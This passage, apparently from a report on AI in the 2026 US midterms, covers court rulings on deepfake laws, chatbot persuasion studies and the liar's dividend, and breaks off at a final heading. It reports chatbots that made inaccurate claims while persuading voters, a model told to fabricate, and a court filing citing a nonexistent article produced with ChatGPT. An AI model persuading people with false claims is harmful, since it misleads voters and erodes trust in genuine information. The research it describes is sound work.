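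California argued on appeal that the law did not treat platforms as publishers making editorial decisions, because it left them no discretion over whether to remove a deepfake. X replied in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that Congress passed Section 230 partly to stop governments from taking that discretion away. X's argument is stronger, because the appeals court hearing the case has repeatedly described removing users' posts as a publisher's job. The appeal was still pending in March 2026.

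The ruling protects only X and Rumble, though other platforms could raise the same defence. Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, and Section 230 does not protect the person who makes a fake.

In Minnesota, the courts have ruled on who may challenge the state's deepfake law and when. Colloton found that Kohls had no standing (a real injury or a credible threat of one), because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the law and had shared Musk's unlabelled post, did have standing. But the court denied her an injunction because she had waited 16 months to ask for one.

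Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title, while the statute's test is how realistic the video itself is. The objection is fair, because people often repost a clip without its title, as Musk did, and a user who cannot tell whether the ban covers the clip may decide not to share a joke. The court declined to rehear the case.

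X's own suit against Minnesota is also unresolved. In December 2025 a judge threw out its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it risked prosecution, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the new version for the same reason, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

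### Enforcement in Montana

The best-documented attempt to enforce a deepfake law during the 2026 campaign concerned printed flyers. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, altered photographs of Montana candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee in April that he was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

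The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters found that the committee still had reason to fear prosecution. On September 16 she barred the state from enforcing the law against the two plaintiffs, though everyone else in Montana still had to comply. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling purpose but thought the law restricted more speech than it needed to. The order allowed the committee to run ads it had planned for legislative races that autumn, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

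This was one judge's preliminary ruling, but it should worry other states because Montana's law requires disclosure, which most of them chose as the safer approach. The law covered negative ads, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), and Watters found that it discriminated by viewpoint. That may have made it unusually vulnerable. A rule that applied equally to flattering deepfakes would avoid that objection, though perhaps not the others.

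### What California's AI Transparency Act leaves out

California's AI Transparency Act regulates companies that make AI tools, not people who talk about elections. It applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Ahmed explains that these companies must mark the images their tools generate and give the public a free way to detect synthetic media. The Act also covers video and audio. The required mark is hidden and must identify the company, the system and the time of creation. Companies must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to include it, so the Act did not require Google to keep a visible watermark on every Gemini image.

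The Act does not cover text, so a chatbot can write a false news story without marking it as AI-made. It also does not apply to smaller AI companies. It does not prohibit deceptive images or require a campaign to tell viewers that it used AI. Large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find in a file, but only from January 2027, two months after the midterms.

### The case for and against election deepfake laws

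The best argument for these laws, made in Public Citizen's state-by-state *Tracker*, is that someone could release a fake days or hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it. Fact-checkers took about a day to expose the Russian video about James Talarico, which appeared two weeks before the vote. If it had appeared on November 2, many Texans would have voted before seeing a correction. This is a good reason for rules that apply shortly before an election, but a much weaker one for Maryland's year-round ban.

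Opponents respond that the remedy for false speech is more speech. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), which filed a brief against AB 2655, argues that rebuttals still work and that courts should not let the government become "the arbiter of truth in political debate". Minnesota tried to counter this argument with two expert declarations saying that rebuttals are not enough against deepfakes. The judge excluded Jeff Hancock's declaration because it cited a journal article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

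The Montana flyers show why it is hard to separate deception from exaggeration. A voter who believed that a candidate had posed with a pride flag would have been deceived. But campaigns have long exaggerated their opponents' views, and nobody would ask a cartoonist to label the same attack.

A disclosure rule restricts speech less than a ban does, but it also achieves less. A typical rule would cover the ad against Abdul El-Sayed, which showed a fake family photograph, but the sponsor's small label might well satisfy it. If the sponsor had hired actors to pose as El-Sayed's family instead, a rule about AI would not have applied, even though viewers would have formed the same false belief.

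Bans also have gaps. Texas's ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, a period that began on October 4 in 2026. Ken Paxton released his ad with an AI-generated Talarico about a month before that, so the ban could have applied only if the ad was still running in October. The Russian video appeared well within the period, but Texas had little chance of prosecuting its makers.

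## Did AI-made material change how people voted?

In experiments, AI changes people's political views when they pay attention to it, and part of the change lasts at least a month. Most voters in the midterms came across AI material in passing, in an ad break or a feed, where its effect was probably much smaller. Nobody has measured that effect directly, and nobody can work it out from the election results.

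### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

The best measurements come from studies of chatbots rather than deepfakes. Two studies published on December 4, 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, estimated the persuasion effect of talking about politics with an AI. A persuasion effect is the change in attitude or vote intention that a message causes, measured against people who did not receive it.

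For the *Nature* study, researchers asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election whether they leaned towards Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The participants answered again after three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025).

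In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Because the chatbots argued for opposing candidates, this gap overstates the effect of either one alone. Compared with before the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised support for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 1.4 points.

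The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada's 2025 election, the gap between the two chatbots was 8.4 points in support for Mark Carney and 9.8 points for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, it was 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. These estimates are rough; the margin of error for the Trzaskowski figure, for example, runs from 4.5 to 14.4 points. American voters were probably harder to move because nearly all of them already had a firm opinion of Trump.

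Much of the persuasion came from facts and evidence. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid them, the support it added fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

The *Science* study was far larger but dealt with policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. In the last of three experiments, the models moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

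In the *Science* study, some people read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading the message, a difference of 2.9 points, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the *Science* study's larger sample makes it better at detecting a difference of that size.

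Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, but the settings that led them to do this also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of settings, which the researchers estimated would move opinion by 15.9 points, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to the persuasive effect once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test of outright lying, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. These results suggest that people who have no time to check a claim respond about equally to true and false ones, which would help anyone whose case has few true facts to support it.

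Operators do not need the best models either. Special training raised the persuasive effect of a small model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The leading models have also kept getting more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI out-persuaded elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

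### Deepfakes compared with other media

Most of the material that worried experts in 2026 was non-interactive, such as deepfake videos. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran the best-known experiment on deepfake video. They placed invented political scandals in a simulated news feed, as a deepfake video for some people and as audio or text for others. More than 40% of the people who saw the deepfake believed it, but about the same share believed the audio and text versions.

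Researchers at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as genuine media and scored as high or higher for credibility, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

The two results are consistent. A good deepfake persuades people as well as a real recording does, but a recording may not persuade them much more than a written report of the same event. The deepfake's main advantage is that it can supply "evidence" of something that never happened. Neither result shows how many people would change their vote, since someone can believe a scandal about a candidate and still prefer that candidate.

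Experiments on AI-made campaign ads would be even closer to what voters saw in 2026. But Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that in mid-September such ads were already widespread and it was unclear whether they would get people to vote.

### From a paid survey to a busy feed

People in a survey experiment have agreed to watch or read the material to the end, and they answer the question minutes later without hearing from the other side. A voter scrolling through a feed may watch the same video for only two seconds, see a rebuttal in the next post and vote two weeks later.

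*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments pay people to take the first step. In the paper's experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition, or talked to a chatbot that made the same case. The teacher and the chatbot were about equally persuasive.

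| Study | Participants | What they received | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | 2,306 | A chatbot arguing for Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points on candidate preference | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | A chatbot arguing one side of an issue | 8.6 to 11.8 points on agreement in the last experiment | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
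| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | A chatbot or a three-minute video on tuition | About 13 points more support from either | About 5 points after five weeks |

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the teacher's video with real 30- to 60-second campaign ads on three issues. The chatbot still did no better than the ads.

Ordinary campaigning has small effects outside the laboratory. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* and *Science* studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) give a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, co-written by Kalla, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

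Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in real life for YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, but individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The effect of chatbots is further limited because people have to choose to talk to them. When the researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the ad but only 73 wrote at least two messages.

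The paper nevertheless estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. This ranking depends on keeping the chatbot's full survey effect while cutting the video's lasting effect of 5 points to 1% of its size, the lowest figure any expert gave. At the experts' median of 14%, a video ad would win one vote per 143 viewings, for about $7. That is about a tenth of the cost of using a chatbot with unpaid users recruited through Meta ads.

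The same arithmetic gives a sense of scale for the fake accusation against James Talarico. One post of the video drew more than 1.3 million views. Suppose that every view came from a different Texas voter, and that the video was as persuasive as the teacher's:

**votes changed = 1,300,000 × 0.05 × 0.14 = 9,100**

Replacing 14% with the experts' lowest and highest answers gives 650 or 39,000. Texas voters surely accounted for far fewer than 1.3 million views, since people elsewhere also watched the video and bots may have inflated the count. But an accusation of assault could affect those who believed it much more than an argument about tuition would. The calculation shows why a million views might change only a few thousand votes, but it cannot be used to determine how many votes this video changed.

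### Propaganda that changes the subject

Votes may be the wrong thing to measure. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University think Russian operations often try to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) sets out this approach and covers how influence operations affect the prominence of ideas. Linvill, Warren and their colleagues published a test of it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in late 2026.

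The study follows 11 false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread over a year and a half by Storm-1516, the Russian network behind the Talarico video. The stories accused him or his wife of corruptly acquiring luxuries, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti sports car and $1 million worth of Cartier jewellery.

These details made the stories easy to trace. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in posts about Zelenskyy before the story appeared, and it is hard to discuss the story without it. The researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy each week and calculate what share also contained "Cartier". Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that this required only counts, which are easier to get from X than the posts themselves, though the team also read a large sample in full to check for anything odd. Economists call this design an event study because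 it compares the weeks before and after an event.

*State-sponsored agenda setting* reports that the telltale words appeared in almost no posts about Zelenskyy before a story's release, in an average of 7.5% the week after, and in 1% the following week. The researchers also used a language model to identify posts that linked Zelenskyy with corruption in general, and that share rose from 10% to about 17%. The two increases are almost the same size, which suggests that the false stories added to the talk of corruption instead of replacing existing complaints. The researchers found that the stories had also spread to Google searches.

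There is strong evidence that the network caused the talk about Cartier and the other luxuries, because nothing else would have made those words appear so suddenly. The evidence is a little weaker for talk about corruption in general, because a real scandal could have broken in the same week, though that is unlikely to have happened 11 times. These stories were also well documented, but some of Storm-1516's other false stories may have gone unnoticed, and including them would lower the average.

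The count of posts about the Cartier story includes those that mock it as well as those from people who believe it. Linvill argues that talk can matter even when people don't believe the story, because policymakers may mistake what they see online for public opinion. This is a reasonable account of the network's aim, and 8% of the conversation about a national leader is a lot for a made-up story. But getting people to talk is a lower bar for success, because an operation could do it every month without changing a vote or a policy.

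Timing would limit such an effect in an election. If the Talarico story faded as quickly as those about Zelenskyy, most discussion of it would have ended before November 3. But early voting in Texas had started the day before the video appeared, so some people voted while discussion was at its peak.

The Zelenskyy study measures the work of a Russian network without isolating AI's contribution. An earlier study by some of the same researchers comes closer. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website posing as a news outlet, before and after its operators began using AI tools. Based on nearly 23,000 articles, it found that the site had doubled its output while its articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The additional articles help the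 operators only if they can find more readers for them.

### Reviews after the vote

In late November, NPR published a review of AI advertising with a headline saying the ads "didn't sway voters". Republican strategists explained their losses differently, telling Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. They may be right, but they also have a reason to say so, because they hope to make more of these ads.

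Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them target ads at very specific audiences. The experiments give little reason to expect that tailoring an ad's words to each viewer would make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments added only 0.4 points to its effect, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit. Targeting could still help a campaign avoid spending money on people who have already decided.

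Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful material online, watched social media in the weeks around the vote. On election day, thousands of accounts shared reports of power outages and machine errors at polling places and suggested that these were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting. That night, many of the same accounts called the vote totals statistically implausible. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the rumours did not lead to disruption offline.

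The rumours lost much of their force after Trump told the New York Times he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts suggesting that the election had not been honest, but they did not catch on widely. This is good evidence that political leaders can decide how far a fraud rumour spreads. Such rumours could still be harmful, because the losing side's leader might respond differently next time. The episode also provides little evidence about AI, since a power outage and a misread table of results are enough to start a rumour.

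Because New York University and Georgetown convened researchers days before the election, the group could discuss how people were using AI but not its effect on the vote. The researchers reported that few adults had asked a chatbot about the election and that most political questions were requests for facts. This makes large effects from chatbots unlikely in 2026, since such use is very different from a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot told to be persuasive.

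According to Bode and Groome, election officials in a survey presented at the meeting worried mainly about whether AI would give accurate election information and whether AI-made content would undermine trust in the election process.

### Why the results do not settle the question

Republicans sponsored most of the AI ads and lost both chambers of Congress, and Talarico, who was among the most deepfaked candidates, won. Neither result shows that the ads had no effect.

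Suppose AI-made attacks reduced Talarico's winning margin from six points to five. He would still be a senator. Many other things affected the election, including a national swing strong enough to give Democrats seats in states Republicans had long held. Several groups of voters who had helped elect Trump in 2024 moved towards the Democrats. An effect of a point or less would be impossible to detect among changes like these.

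Comparing candidates who faced AI ads with those who did not would also give a misleading picture of the ads' effect. Campaigns spend money attacking opponents who might beat them, so strong candidates face more deepfakes. Candidates targeted by deepfakes could therefore win more often than others even if every deepfake reduced its target's vote.

Democrats did better than the polls had predicted, but that does not by itself show that the AI attacks on them backfired, because polls can underestimate a party for many reasons. If the attacks had backfired, Democrats would have beaten their polls by more in races with AI attacks than in similar races without them.

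The results make very large effects implausible. If the AI attacks on Talarico had moved the whole Texas electorate by ten points, as a chatbot can move a paid volunteer, he would have needed an enormous lead without them in a state that usually elects Republicans. NPR's headline is right if it means that AI ads did not save the party that used them most, but too strong if it means that the ads changed no votes.

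The same caution would have applied if Talarico had lost narrowly. Many people would then have blamed the deepfakes, with no better evidence.

### What experiment would settle it

Streaming services can show different commercials to different households, so a campaign could test whether an AI-made ad changes how people vote by randomly dividing households into three groups. One group would see the AI-made ad, another a conventional ad making the same claim, and the third an unrelated commercial. Comparing the first and third groups would show the ad's total effect, while comparing the first and second would show the effect of using AI.

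Such an experiment has to be large because the likely effects are small. For a roughly even race, the usual statistical standards require about this many people in each group:

**people per group ≈ 4 ÷ (effect)²**

Detecting an effect of 3 percentage points requires about 4,400 people per group, which an online survey can recruit. Detecting an effect of half a point requires about 160,000. Researchers can lower that number by asking people beforehand how they plan to vote, but the study would still cost far more than most academic budgets allow.

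Turnout is easier to study than vote choice. States record who voted, so researchers can check whether people in each group in a study voted without relying on surveys. Ballots are secret, so to study vote choice, researchers would have to ask people how they voted or randomise whole neighbourhoods and compare the official results.

Deliberately showing a false accusation to a random group of voters just before an election would be unethical, but a platform could randomly limit who sees one that is already spreading. When a suspicious video about a candidate starts to spread, X could stop recommending it to a random half of users and change nothing for the rest. Researchers could then survey both groups about the candidate to learn how much harm the video did. The experiment would also reduce the harm overall.

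### Close races and false voting instructions

Sceptics can also point to the 2024 election. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the fakes voters encountered that year, including the New Hampshire calls in Joe Biden's cloned voice, had limited impact. Even some people who worry about AI think deception is the lesser problem. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Walker that he is less concerned about people being "duped" than about them dismissing genuine material as fake.

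The sceptics are probably right about high-profile general elections such as Talarico's. Most voters in these races already know which party they prefer, both sides advertise heavily, and reporters quickly investigate a scandalous video.

A fake could change the result of a close local race. If 20,000 people vote for a county office and the winner leads by 40 votes, a fake that moves 21 votes from the winner to the loser changes the result. There may be no local reporter to debunk it, and voters may have heard little else about the candidates. The *Nature* study gives some support to the idea that effects are larger where opinions are weaker. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots' effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, compared with two or three points in the presidential race.

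Primaries are also vulnerable, because voters cannot use party labels to choose between candidates from the same party. PolitiFact found that both Democrats and Republicans had used AI in videos for the 2026 Texas primaries.

False voting instructions can do harm without changing which candidate anyone supports. People who believe that their polling place has moved, or that the election is a day later than it is, can miss their chance to vote. Political arguments lose some of their effect over time, but that offers little protection here because the false belief has to last only until the polls close.

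The chatbot experiments provide almost no evidence about this danger, because researchers instructed the chatbots to argue for a candidate, not to keep people from voting. In the American experiment, the chatbots made a candidate's supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote, but did not measurably discourage the opponent's supporters.

The fake Biden calls are the obvious test case, and their limited impact supports the sceptics' view. But Biden won that primary easily, so the result would have looked much the same even if the calls had kept several hundred people home. Researchers could get a better answer from voting records if they had a list of the numbers that Steve Kramer's contractor dialled. They could then compare the turnout of people who got the call with that of similar voters who did not.

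## Do deepfakes make voters doubt genuine material?

Nathaniel Persily fears that people will dismiss real evidence as fake on a large scale. That would happen only if people were bad at telling fakes from real recordings and trusted real recordings less as a result. A politician could then escape a genuine scandal by calling the evidence fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Experiments confirm that people are bad at spotting AI-made video and that a warning about deepfakes can make them doubt a real clip. The evidence that politicians benefit from this doubt is weaker, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a midterm candidate benefiting from calling a genuine recording fake.

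### How well people recognise AI-made video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about equally well on real clips (63.5%) and AI-made ones (61.5%).

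These figures mean participants called about 49% of the clips AI-made, very close to the true share. They could barely tell real from fake, but they mistook fakes for real clips about as often as they mistook real clips for fakes. They did not "question everything", the reaction a specialist described to CBS News.

In a smaller study, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers judged clips with 60% accuracy. The viewers caught 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook more than half of the real nature footage for AI-made video.

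In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called 36% of real clips and 57% of AI-made clips synthetic. Overall, they called about 47% of clips synthetic, although half were AI-made. The researchers conclude that viewers lean towards assuming a video is synthetic, but their averages support this only for nature scenes.

Videos of disasters and other crises are closer to news. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly identified 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones. The researchers did not count "uncertain" answers as correct.

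These tests don't show exactly how well voters can tell whether a campaign video is real. A voter who knows the candidate can ask whether the candidate would say such a thing, a clue that is missing from a clip of a melting glacier. But the participants knew that some clips might be fake, and someone scrolling through a feed may not consider that possibility.

People also misjudge their own ability. Xue and colleagues found that the worst-performing quarter of participants got 45% of the clips right but had expected to get 59%, while the best quarter got 82% and had expected 64%. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they believed were real, though this correlation does not show that overconfidence causes people to share fakes.

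### When doubt is reasonable

If people are this bad at recognising fakes, it can be sensible for them to trust real clips less as fakes become more common. Suppose a viewer judges 65% of clips correctly, whether they are real or fake, and watches 10,000 clips, of which 9,500 are real. She accepts 65% of the real ones, which is 6,175, and is fooled by 35% of the 500 fakes, which is 175. Of the 6,350 clips she judges real, 97% are real. In general:

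**chance that a clip judged real is real = (0.65 × share real) ÷ (0.65 × share real + 0.35 × share fake)**

The table compares this with a feed in which only 60% of the clips are real.

| | 95% of clips real | 60% of clips real |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips she judges real | 6,175 | 3,900 |
| Fakes she judges real | 175 | 1,400 |
| **Chance that a clip she judges real is real** | **97%** | **74%** |
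| Real clips she calls fake | 3,325 | 2,100 |
| Fakes she calls fake | 325 | 2,600 |
| **Chance that a clip she calls fake is genuine** | **91%** | **45%** |

The viewer is equally good at spotting fakes in both cases. But when 40% of clips are fake, a clip that looks real to her has about a one in four chance of being fake, so she has good reason to be less sure of it.

When fakes are rare, her suspicions are usually wrong, as are the flags from a detector that checks every image on a platform. Of the 3,650 clips she calls fake in the first feed, 3,325, or 91%, are genuine. She would be right 95% of the time if she believed everything, compared with 65% using her own judgement. In the second feed, believing everything would make her right only 60% of the time, so her own judgement helps.

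Nobody knows what share of the political video in people's feeds was fake in 2026, but it surely differed by source. A clip on an established broadcaster's website is much more likely to be real than one from an anonymous account. Viewers can therefore often learn more from checking who posted a clip than from studying the picture, but not if they doubt every source equally.

### Trust after seeing a deepfake

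The best-known experiment on deepfakes and trust used a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed each of 2,005 British adults one of three versions. Two were short clips that ended with the insult, and the third was the full video, which then reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is impersonating Obama.

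Only 16% of participants believed that Obama had ever used the insult, but 33% said they did not know. Uncertainty was more common among people who saw a short clip (35% to 37%) than among those who saw the full video (about 28%). People who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less.

By raising uncertainty, the short clips lowered average trust by only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. They had no other measurable effect on trust. Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, so the results may come as much from an explanation reassuring people as from a deepfake unsettling them.

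A later Irish study, reported in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, found that 76% to 78% of participants recognised each invented story as fake, but 33% also called a true story fake. That suggests widespread suspicion, although the 33% figure comes from only one true story, which some people might have doubted anyway.

A fall in trust is different from an improvement in discernment, the ability to tell real from fake. Suppose a viewer labels 65% of fake clips and 35% of real clips as fake. If those figures rise to 75% and 45%, she catches more fakes only because she has become more suspicious of everything. If they change to 75% and 25%, she has become better at telling fake clips from real ones. A study that reports only how many fakes people caught can't show which change occurred.

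The Marist poll and the consultants' survey did not test whether people trust genuine recordings. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* cites Pew Research Center surveys in which most Americans had heard of AI-made images or videos, but far fewer felt confident that they could tell them from real ones. People do poorly in tests of this skill, so their low confidence is realistic, but it does not mean that they reject what they see.

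Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks deepfakes could make voters doubt genuine material. She told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people for months, and the experiments so far measure reactions to one or a few videos.

### Do the warnings add to the doubt?

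Warnings meant to prevent deception may cause some of the doubt. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two online experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording, and half saw a deepfake. Some in each half also saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

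Among people who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. But the warning also made people who saw the real recording more likely to call it fake, and it did not help anyone tell the two versions apart.

In the other experiment, 1,925 people watched only a genuine clip, in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised in 2002 to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning again made people more likely to think the clip was fake, and it changed which policies they associated with Romney. This effect is harmful because it left voters with a less accurate idea of what a politician had said.

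The experiments' design probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary news coverage. Viewers may reasonably take a warning directly above a video as a hint that it is fake, while an article about deepfakes they read last week gives no such hint about a particular clip. The clips also showed surprising statements, which are easier to doubt. But news coverage reaches people repeatedly, and the experiments did not test repeated exposure.

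Teaching people what to look for in a deepfake may work better than only warning them that fakes exist. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Such training should be judged mainly by whether people still believe genuine videos afterwards.

Accurate labels on individual videos also leave some doubt about the genuine ones. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* reports a study in which people watched real and fake videos of Joe Biden, each labelled as real or fake. They later remembered the source correctly for 94% of statements from deepfakes but only 84% of statements from real videos, so they were more likely to misremember real material as fake than the reverse. Still, accuracy was far higher than in tests without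 labels.

News coverage can overstate the research. Chadwick writes that the Washington Post's editors changed the headline on a summary of the Obama study just before publication, and that the new headline "somewhat misrepresents" the findings. In 2021, Ternovski and colleagues searched the sites of five major American news organisations for "deepfake" and got 11,700 results, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger".

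The experts who issued warnings in October 2026 could therefore have added to the doubt they described, because telling voters that they can no longer believe their eyes gives them a reason to reject all videos, including genuine ones. Experts still have no reason to stay silent when a particular video is fake. If they say that a video of James Talarico comes from a stolen identity, voters have a reason to reject just that video.

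### When politicians call real evidence fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the largest study of the effect it is named after. It reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of the statement, and others read a report based on its transcript. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active to avoid affecting a real election.

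Participants then read a response that the researchers had invented. In some versions, the politician said there was so much misinformation that nobody could know what was true. In others, the politician blamed opponents for spreading a fake. A comparison group saw no response.

Both claims worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations on average, a small to medium effect by the usual conventions. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of fakery. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

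The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons found a benefit, of 0.14 standard deviations. It appeared in November 2022, just after the midterms, for a politician who blamed opponents. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, so greater awareness may have made the excuse more believable. Strong partisan feeling after the election is another possible explanation.

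Two details make the result for written reports less alarming. A politician who called a story fake did better than one who apologised, but not significantly better than one who simply denied it. Politicians could always deny things, so AI may add little to the advantage they already had. The claims also won politicians support with no measurable effect on general trust in the media, though trust was already low. By contrast, Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which works on verifying digital records, told The American Prospect that liars gain credibility by eroding trust in real images.

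The weak result for video is the most relevant to deepfakes, but it may be out of date. All the experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing video from a written description. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a 2024 summary for general readers, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno described their finding on video as how things stood "currently".

A later study, *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), suggests the opposite. In it, 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring during a speech. They read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated the politician about 4.2 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

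The gap is large, but most of it probably does not come from doubt about the video. Believing that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap, according to the researchers' analysis. An apology for being drunk at work admits the offence, and people may have rated the politicians lower for that. Every group in the study saw a response from the politician, so the results can't separate how much lying helped the politicians from how much confessing hurt them.

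The German study also produced a result that may matter more: people were undecided about whether a real video had been manipulated, even after the politician in it had apparently admitted it was real. He was Dade Phelan, then the speaker of the Texas House of Representatives and one of the two politicians in the study. Participants rated whether the clip was technically manipulated on a scale where 4 meant undecided, and those who had read Phelan's supposed apology rated his clip 4.1 on average. Being asked about manipulation may itself have made them suspicious, but this is the kind of doubt that experts feared.

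Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, also before the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Their participants, mostly students, had no vote in the politicians' elections and watched a speech in a foreign language. Nobody appears to have repeated the American experiment with voters since realistic AI video became common, so the finding that the excuse is weak against video may no longer hold.

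If voters give little weight to a candidate who falsely says that a video is fake, they may give just as little to one who is telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues suggest that politicians who rebut actual deepfakes may get no "truth-teller's dividend". Talarico needed voters to believe such a rebuttal, though fact-checkers supported him.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

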